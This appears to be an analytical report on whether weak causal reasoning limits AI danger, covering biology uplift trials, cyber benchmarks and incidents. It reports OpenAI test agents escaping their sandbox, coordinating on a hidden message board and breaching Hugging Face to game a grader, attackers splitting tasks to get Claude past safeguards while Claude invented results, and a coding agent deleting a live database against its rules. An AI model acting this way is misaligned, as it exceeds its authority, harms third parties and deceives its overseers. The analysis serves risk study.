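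An attacker also has to diagnose an unfamiliar causal system when working out why a program crashes. But source code specifies exactly how each value in the program is computed from earlier ones, so it is close to a complete structural causal model. Agents in ACED, the benchmark with the failing greenhouse, never saw the equations. An agent working on a program can also change one input, run the program and look at the result as many times as it needs to. GPT-6 Astra's 88.0% on SRE-Bench suggests that hiding the source code is not enough to stop it if it can still inspect and probe the finished program.

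OpenAI has tested this kind of causal diagnosis more directly, using 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra got 78% of them right, compared with 43% of ACED's repairs. The tests differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much having code to read helps. But the results show that a model can be good at diagnosing software even if it is poor at diagnosing artificial greenhouses.

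### Biology on paper

AI systems have done well on written biology tests for some time. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on 322 questions of this kind, while OpenAI estimates that an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31%. The model did worse at finding serious errors in common laboratory procedures and explaining how to fix them, scoring 41% against 54% for the 80th-percentile expert.

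*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of written or computer-based tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten alternated between working with AI models and working with the internet alone, while the other 47 mostly did one task under one condition. The team estimated that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

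That ratio is large partly because accuracy started low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* notes that it rose from about 5% to about 17%, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. They beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a beginner in charge, which suggests that in these tasks the beginner limited the model more than they supplied judgement it lacked.

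### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were given the leading models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous requests, and the other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

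Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. For almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with AI than without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

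The trial was too small to determine whether AI helped, because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

Smaller trials add little certainty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, reports that the pilot had five people in each group and a trend in favour of AI. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people and no evidence of uplift. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the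 AI company Reflection, describes a planning exercise that instead compared beginners using the company's new model with beginners using Kimi K3, a model already available, to estimate how much danger a release would add. This exercise was also small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

Even a known uplift would not translate directly into a risk of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of Hong and colleagues' trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The original trial also left out some of the work a real project would require, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

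### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

An obvious explanation for the result is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which nobody can learn from text. This fits with the fact that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

But in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found a second cause in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them in the laboratory. This choice takes no manual skill, because the answer follows from the written sequences. Of the 60 people with AI who got this far, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right pieces. However, many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. A few others chose the right pieces but the wrong method of joining them.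 That left 29 people with any chance of success, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

The hands-on step may therefore be easier than the trial seemed to show, though people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Repeating the trial with newer models could find more uplift, but nobody can know how much without running it.

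Exact calculation seems to have mattered little here. Diluting a solution takes only simple arithmetic, and ordinary software matches DNA sequences exactly. A model that could call such software might have avoided many of the wrong choices, but the trial did not test this.

Diagnosis is a more serious difficulty. When cells die or a reaction fails, someone has to work out why, and a beginner can't easily tell whether the model's explanation is right. A trained biologist could ask better questions and reject bad advice, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues' trial and the Los Alamos pilot both used beginners, so neither measures how much AI would help someone who already has the skills.

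### Predicting and choosing experiments

Models still have trouble with biological systems that nobody has described. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to predict the results of unpublished experiments by its academic and commercial partners. In one test, the model was given the effects of about half of a set of small changes to a protein and had to predict the rest. Its predictions explained 40% of the variation (R² = 0.40), up from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provisionally set 60% as the level that would suggest a dangerous ability to design new biological agents. In another test, the model had to predict which viruses can enter which animals' cells. The best version scored 0.45, barely above the older model's 0.43 and far below the threshold of 0.75.

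These questions are about the effects of interventions, either changing a protein or pairing a virus with a new host. However, OpenAI calls them proxies, and it chose the thresholds from internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. A low score shows that the model can't replace the experiment, but the model might still help someone choose which experiments to run.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well agents decide what to do next in laboratory research. It gave them the records of 20 real projects, each up to a point where the scientists had to make such a decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. *LabBench* based its criteria on what each laboratory decided,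 so it may have penalised some sensible alternatives.

If a single sentence is enough, a person with good judgement could make up for much of the weakness. An expert working with an agent may be able to do much more than a beginner with the same agent or the agent alone, but the study did not test such teams.

### How long an agent can work alone

Researchers often express autonomy as a time horizon. They time skilled people on many tasks, then estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, so no one could rely on it to finish such a task. The model itself may take more or less than two hours.

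AISI measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to answer directly, without written reasoning, so these figures measure how difficult a problem they can solve that way. AISI warns that the model's training data may have included some of the problems. An agent with tools and room to reason in writing should be able to handle much longer tasks, but the mathematics figure doesn't indicate how much longer.

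For agents attacking software, OpenAI reports how long the machine ran, such as the 29 hours and then 12 hours on the browser. This differs from the time a person would need, because an agent with 64 helpers may do far more in an hour than one person, or may waste most of it. Success meant a working attack that experts had checked. These cases prove that the model can sustain such work without guidance, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

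On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra completed the ten long attack scenarios 59% of the time on average and solved nine of them at least once. Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2% on the same benchmark for Mythos Preview, from a few months earlier. A criminal who can keep trying may need only one success, so a 41% failure rate offers less protection than it would if every attempt had to work.

### Feedback from computers and from laboratories

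If testing an idea on a program takes one second, an agent could test 43,200 ideas in 12 hours, one after another. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people spent days building a piece of DNA, then waited up to a day to learn whether its sequence was right. Even if that wait were the only delay, 39 daily sessions would allow fewer than 40 rounds of testing.

Software is also easy to copy, so an agent that ruins one copy can start again with another, and many helpers can work on separate copies at once. Each laboratory attempt uses up materials, equipment and somebody's time. Results are also clearer on a computer, because a program usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state. In a laboratory, cells may die because of the experimenter's change, or because of contamination, rough handling or a bad batch of nutrients. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday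 wet-lab science* describes routine laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. One result often can't settle the question, so the experimenter has to repeat the slow step.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same comparison for research in general. Checking a proof or a program costs almost nothing, but a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, *Scientific American*, September 2026) describes a survey of 637 scientists that is consistent with this. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

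Fast feedback can make up for a poor causal model. An agent that guesses wrong nine times out of ten will soon find the right answer if it can check each guess in a second, but may never find it if each check takes a week. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover by acting, are consistent with this. It scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. It learned new causal rules efficiently in a setting where every action had an immediate result.

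Weak causal understanding should therefore limit an attacker least when the agent can practise on a copy of the target. It should matter more on a live network that the agent can't copy, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and most in a laboratory trying to make something new. Following a known recipe falls in between, because others have already discovered the causes, but someone still has to diagnose any failures. No study has tested this ranking directly, for example by giving the same agent the same problem with fast and slow feedback.

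Automation could narrow the gap. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test combining biology with programming, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that automated laboratories could let models explore dangerous designs faster by generating experimental data and learning from it. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, told Hall that such laboratories are expensive for now and mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry. A robot can work through the night and measure more precisely than a beginner, but the cells still take time to grow.

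## Incidents with AI systems in use

Real incidents involve defenders, who were missing from OpenAI's laboratory tests, and any mistakes by the people in charge of the AI system. One confirmed incident proves that a harm is possible, even if a benchmark had suggested that AI systems were too weak to cause it.

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often harm happens. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. That count excludes attackers whom Anthropic missed and those who used other companies' models, and some of the banned users may not have harmed anyone. It could also rise because Anthropic got better at catching people, even if misuse stayed the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes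 more recent cases in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, but it also covers only cases that Anthropic noticed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence about this case is unusually good because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what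 they mark in the text.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The exact instructions are unknown because OpenAI left them out of its August report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

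OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up, but some looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents in training had first done this in May. By 4 July they were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests.

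On 8 July an agent started a new message board on the same server. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

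The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials publicly visible online. The next day, agents used credentials like these and further unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of connected computers.

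### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said at first that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read in the published description of ExploitGym that the grader also checks whether an agent got its flag by exploiting the intended flaw.

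OpenAI's own version of the grader made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept working on the attack days after finding the right flag, which did not improve their scores.

The agents were therefore wrong about what determined their scores, which is a causal question. However, this is weak evidence of poor causal reasoning, because their belief was reasonable given the public description. They also ran experiments to learn more about the test system. For example, some agents tried to shut down the programs they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace them with easier versions that the agents had made. An agent that did this would probably fail its own task, but the others could learn from the result. These experiments were interventions in Pearl's sense, and the agents chose them in a system that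 nobody had designed to test causal reasoning. The experiments gave the group some useful information, although Wijk and colleagues never saw the replacement succeed.

### The damage and how the attack ended

The agents ran commands on 41 of the worker machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials for several internal systems, and copied some private data into public datasets. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. The agents also used accounts on four other services.

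Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The attack still succeeded because the agents could quickly try another approach when one failed. They were also careful with destructive commands. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told readers of the company's report that whenever the agents sent one to its cloud systems, they used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out.

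Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The defenders' work may not be the only reason the intrusion ended. Activity had already dropped on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the grader.

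OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its computers. An alert that day led staff to investigate the activity, which they connected to Hugging Face and began shutting down on 20 July. Staff had missed earlier chances to catch the agents. One team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and on 27 June security staff traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run but decided that the run did not need to stop.

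OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not using it on these tests. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In another experiment, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave like this, but it shows that agents can carry out a long attack on a real company without anyone directing them.

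More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part, often after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some agents instead recognised that the attack was unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

### OpenAI's test of whether it could happen again

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and an opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

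GPT-6 Astra more likely stayed within bounds because of its training than for lack of skill, since it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting software. After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and said it was already building much of this work into its next models.

A record of no failures, like a perfect score in arithmetic, does not rule out a low failure rate. Even a very low rate could matter when a company runs many agents. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and just one of them started the message board. If one agent in 1,000 did something it was not allowed to do, a run of 20,000 would include about 20 such agents.

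The result may also depend on the setting. A few days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discusses outside tests described in the same system card. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software, to reach the programs that depend on it.

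### An espionage campaign that used Claude

No human directed the Hugging Face attack. In an earlier operation that Anthropic described in November 2025, people set the goals and left most of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

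The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told it that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also wrote software that divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own. The attacks relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. Claude did most of the work in between. It mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

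Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second, too fast for a person to type. But the company could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so the estimate leaves out any work they did without it, and Claude's true share could be lower. The estimate also measures effort, not importance. Choosing a target, for example, takes little time, but the attack can't begin until it's done.

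Claude made mistakes throughout the campaign, often overstating what it had found and sometimes making things up. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of the errors would have been easy to catch, for example by trying the passwords. The errors did not stop the campaign, which ended after Anthropic noticed the activity and spent ten days investigating it and banning the accounts.

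Several outsiders doubted the account. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Without such details, outsiders also can't verify how much of the work Claude did. Murray suggests that Claude's errors may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. Good defences could also explain it, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have breached without AI.

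In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a harsher criticism, accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and it used the same document to recommend AI for cyber defence. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that any particular claim is false, and Anthropic would have had little reason to describe the model's mistakes if it only wanted to make the model look formidable. The missing evidence is a better reason for caution. The case is good evidence that attackers used an AI agent for a large part of a real operation, but weaker evidence of exactly how large that part was.

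### A database deleted in nine seconds

An AI system can also do damage when nobody involved wants it to. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, instead of asking for help.

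The volume held the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. According to founder Jer Crane's account in the AI Incident Database, a single command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. The company and its customers spent the next 30 hours in crisis. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

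When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked (quoted in Robot Central's *AI agent goes rogue*). If the reply is accurate, the agent wrongly predicted the effect of an intervention, deleting the volume. But a model's explanations of its own behavior are poor evidence, as Claude's account of its own addition showed, and the agent may never have considered the effect on the live system. In either case, it took an irreversible step without finding out what the volume contained.

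The agent failed to predict the effect of its action, but this does not show that it was incapable of predicting it. It lacked a specific fact about how PocketOS had arranged its storage, and a capable engineer who did not check could have made the same mistake. Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he pointed out that Railway let one command delete a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, and that the agent's credentials worked outside the staging environment.

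Any one of several ordinary precautions would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. At first, PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand, but a later report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the incident ended well because Railway intervened.

### How ability and error affected the harm

| Case | What the AI had to do | What it got wrong | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
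| Hugging Face | Find unknown flaws and combine them over several days | Tried to defeat a check that the grader did not make | Hugging Face's response; the end of many agents' runs |
| Espionage | Use standard tools against targets that people chose | Overstated or invented results | Anthropic's bans; perhaps the errors |
| PocketOS | Send one command | Deleted live data while working on a test system | Railway's help |

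These incidents required very different levels of skill. The attack on Hugging Face took advanced technical ability, while the PocketOS agent needed only a valid credential and a command that any beginner could send. A more skilled agent might have checked what it was deleting and avoided the accident.

The errors also had different effects in each incident. In the espionage campaign, they slowed the attackers and may have saved some of the targets. At PocketOS, the error caused the harm. At Hugging Face, a false belief about how OpenAI's grader worked prolonged the attack. Agents that already had the right answer kept going, though many of them would have had no reason to if they had understood the grader.

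The agents at Hugging Face simulated destructive commands before running them, while the agent at PocketOS apparently acted on a guess. These incidents show that AI agents can check the effects of their actions in advance but don't always do so. The models and tasks differed, so the incidents don't show that one model understood causes better than the other.

None of these accounts lists a wrong calculation as a cause. That is only weak evidence that calculation errors rarely cause accidents, because people notice a missing database within minutes, while hidden errors like those Ran and colleagues found in environmental calculations may never be discovered. Even when a wrong figure leads to a bad decision, the people involved may not realise that an AI system produced the figure.

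## Whether these weaknesses limit near-term danger

The known incidents caused limited harm, so the argument from weakness could still be right about larger dangers. The argument assumes that serious harm requires the abilities AI systems are said to lack. The best-known people who expect little danger mostly give reasons other than these weaknesses.

### What sceptics and worriers have argued

In *The Secret's Out*, the columnist Ann Coulter (2026) gives a popular form of the argument, writing that it is hard to scare her about AI "when my Roomba still gets stuck under the couch". When she asked Google's Gemini to correct her punctuation without changing any of the language, it deleted sentences without telling her. It refused to edit another column because of derogatory generalisations, but edited it after she replaced the names of the groups with words like "Icelandic".

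Coulter infers that AI can't be dangerous from its failures at easy tasks, none of which involve causal reasoning or arithmetic. But the abilities of AI systems are too uneven to support that inference, and two of her examples suggest that AI could be dangerous. A system that deletes sentences when told to change nothing could also delete something more important, and she got past a safeguard by swapping a few words.

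In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) gives different reasons for rejecting predictions of extinction by 2030. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and he doesn't think they are superintelligent yet. Even if both were true, he argues, someone would still have to explain how every human would die. In his view, people who predict extinction know very little about how war works. But he also writes that AI is already doing harm, and he considers the growing power of the leading companies highly dangerous.

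Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, comes closest to making the whole argument that weak causal understanding limits near-term danger. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October that language models lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. Park Ji-eun (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that he also called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He does not derive the second claim from the first in either report. Controlling humanity is also far more ambitious than doing serious harm.

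LeCun has other reasons too. He expects AI to improve gradually and in many fields, without a sudden leap to a system that could dominate people, and he thinks better safeguards can contain the risk of cyberattacks. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he attributes incidents like the Hugging Face attack to badly designed test environments and says the agents did exactly what people had asked. He has a point about the test environment, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

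Pearl's work supports the claim that language models have trouble with causes, but he does not conclude that AI is safe. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Making Sense, he said that more data and computing power will not turn language models into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but that he sees no computational obstacle to building an AGI that improves itself and endangers humanity. He also said that language models are already dangerous in the wrong hands. In November he and Marcus signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control.

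In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that people can limit its power even as it becomes more capable. This argument would still hold if AI systems were excellent at causal reasoning.

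On the other side, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the event, *'Sock puppets'*, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

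The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published five months before the attack on Hugging Face, falls between these positions. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. This resembles the linking premise, but it concerns only loss of control and a different set of abilities. A system could become much better at working autonomously and still make mistakes in long sums.

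### Harm that needs neither ability

An AI system can do damage because it does not foresee what its actions will cause. In Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun himself asks how anyone could make sure that a system will act safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. For example, an agent working on a test system deleted PocketOS's live database. In accidents like this one, the weakness makes harm more likely, contrary to the linking premise.

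Some deliberate harm needs little causal understanding either. Someone who wants to send 10,000 people convincing fake messages from their banks needs fluent writing and a list of addresses. The criminal already knows why the trick works, so the model doesn't need that understanding.

A defender of the premise can reply that such harms are limited. A careless agent can damage only what its credentials let it reach, and people can revoke those credentials once they notice the damage. Fraud is harmful, but it doesn't end civilisations. A catastrophe would probably require many correct steps in a row, which a system is unlikely to complete by accident.

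This is a fair reply, but it changes the argument by taking "serious harm" to mean catastrophe, so the conclusion is only that catastrophe is unlikely. How much these weaknesses limit harm also depends on how much people let AI systems control. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 tasks, it will make one every 100 days at 1,000 tasks a day, but the same agent will make 100 a day at ten million tasks a day.

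Fixing the weakness would not reduce every danger, either. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, which predict how the world will change in response to an action. He wants AI systems to plan with these predictions, and expects this to make them safer. Pearl sees a danger in the same kind of ability. In an interview with The Peterman Post, he compares a system that learns by experiment to a baby in a crib finding out which toys make a noise. If a robot had a baby's urge to control its surroundings, he says, "you and I become part of the environment". It might then learn to control people too, for example by blackmailing them.

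LeCun and Pearl could both be right. An agent that foresees the results of its actions should cause fewer accidents, but it would also be better at getting past people who try to stop it. Weak causal understanding therefore increases the danger from accidents and reduces the danger from a system that acts against its operators. The net effect depends on which of these changes is larger.

### Abilities that tools and people can supply

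There is little reason to think that weak arithmetic limits the danger from an AI system that can run a program. A criminal has no reason to deny the system a calculator, and an agent that can operate a computer already has one. The system may still choose the wrong calculation, but that is a weakness of judgement rather than arithmetic.

Causal understanding can't be supplied by a program so easily, but other people can supply it. Language models already draw on causes that people have found and written about, so Pearl proposes a stricter test in the Peterman Post interview. The system would get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and could run some experiments, but would have to work as an automated scientist without access to articles on the internet. He doesn't think today's language models could pass.

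Someone who wants to do harm in a familiar way doesn't need a system that could pass this test, because published knowledge already covers the causes. The person using the system may also know the target well, and can run an experiment and report the result. A system's ability to pass the test would matter more to someone trying to make something nobody has made before.

The best reply is that AI may add little for anyone, beginner or expert. A beginner may be unable to use good advice or recognise bad advice, which is one possible reason why the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. An expert can judge the advice but may not need it.

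However, AI can increase the harm that skilled people do simply by doing more of the work, because even experts are short of time. In one example from the espionage campaign that used Claude, the model worked at least six times as long as the human operator, so one person could have directed six such jobs at once. The operators could have gained a lot from this without learning anything from Claude about how to break into a network.

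This objection is much weaker when the danger is that a system acts against its operators. People will not knowingly make up for the weaknesses of a system they are trying to stop. The system would have to deceive them, pay them or find someone who wanted to help. Each is possible, but each gives people a chance to notice.

### How far a 50% success rate can go

A system may also do harm with an ability that often fails. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an agent has a 50% chance of success each time it tries one. With a single try per step, its chance of completing the plan is

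0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

If it can try each step up to five times, it gets stuck only when all five tries fail. This happens once in 32 times if the tries are independent, so the chance of completing the plan is

(1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ = (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 73%.

The agent has not become more skilled. The extra tries add little work, because an agent that moves on as soon as a try works needs fewer than two tries per step on average.

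The calculation assumes that the agent can tell when a try has failed and keeps its progress. If every failure sent it back to the first step, it would need to start the plan more than 1,300 times to have the same 73% chance. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success is no better off, because it goes on to the next step without what it needs.

It also matters whether anyone reacts. Suppose each failed try has some chance of ending the plan for good, because a defender notices it or because it destroys something the agent can't replace. With up to five tries per step, the results are:

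| Chance that a failed try ends the plan | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Unreliability therefore protects people best when failures are visible or irreversible. High costs have a similar effect because they limit the number of tries. An agent limited to two tries per step completes the plan 5.6% of the time, even if nobody is watching. The first row of the table roughly describes an attacker who practises on a private copy of a program, and a much lower row describes someone who has to get past alert guards.

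The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. An agent that fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, the agent can always do half of all steps and never the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 50%, but its chance of completing ten randomly chosen steps stays at 0.1% however often it tries.

Real agents are probably somewhere in between. In ACED, the benchmark with the failing greenhouse, GPT-6 Astra repaired many systems but almost never one whose failure had two independent causes, and more tries of the same kind might not have helped. A different model or a person might help more, because they are less likely to miss the same things.

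Dependence between steps can also help an attacker. Suppose half of all companies are badly defended, and an agent succeeds at every step of a ten-step plan against them but fails at every step against the rest. A researcher who tested each step on randomly chosen companies would find a 50% success rate and might conclude that the whole plan works once in 1,024 times. In fact it would work against half of the companies, with one try per step. An attacker willing to target any company would soon find a vulnerable one.

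A low success rate therefore does not by itself show that a system is safe. The sceptic's best reply is that failed attempts at the worst harms are the hardest to hide and repeat. An agent can discard a thousand failed programs without anyone knowing, but a failed attempt to take over a power station would bring in the police and probably lead every other power station to improve its security.

### Whether the weakness will last

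Even a weakness that protects people now may be gone before the end of 2029. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had been too cautious. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress pretty well.

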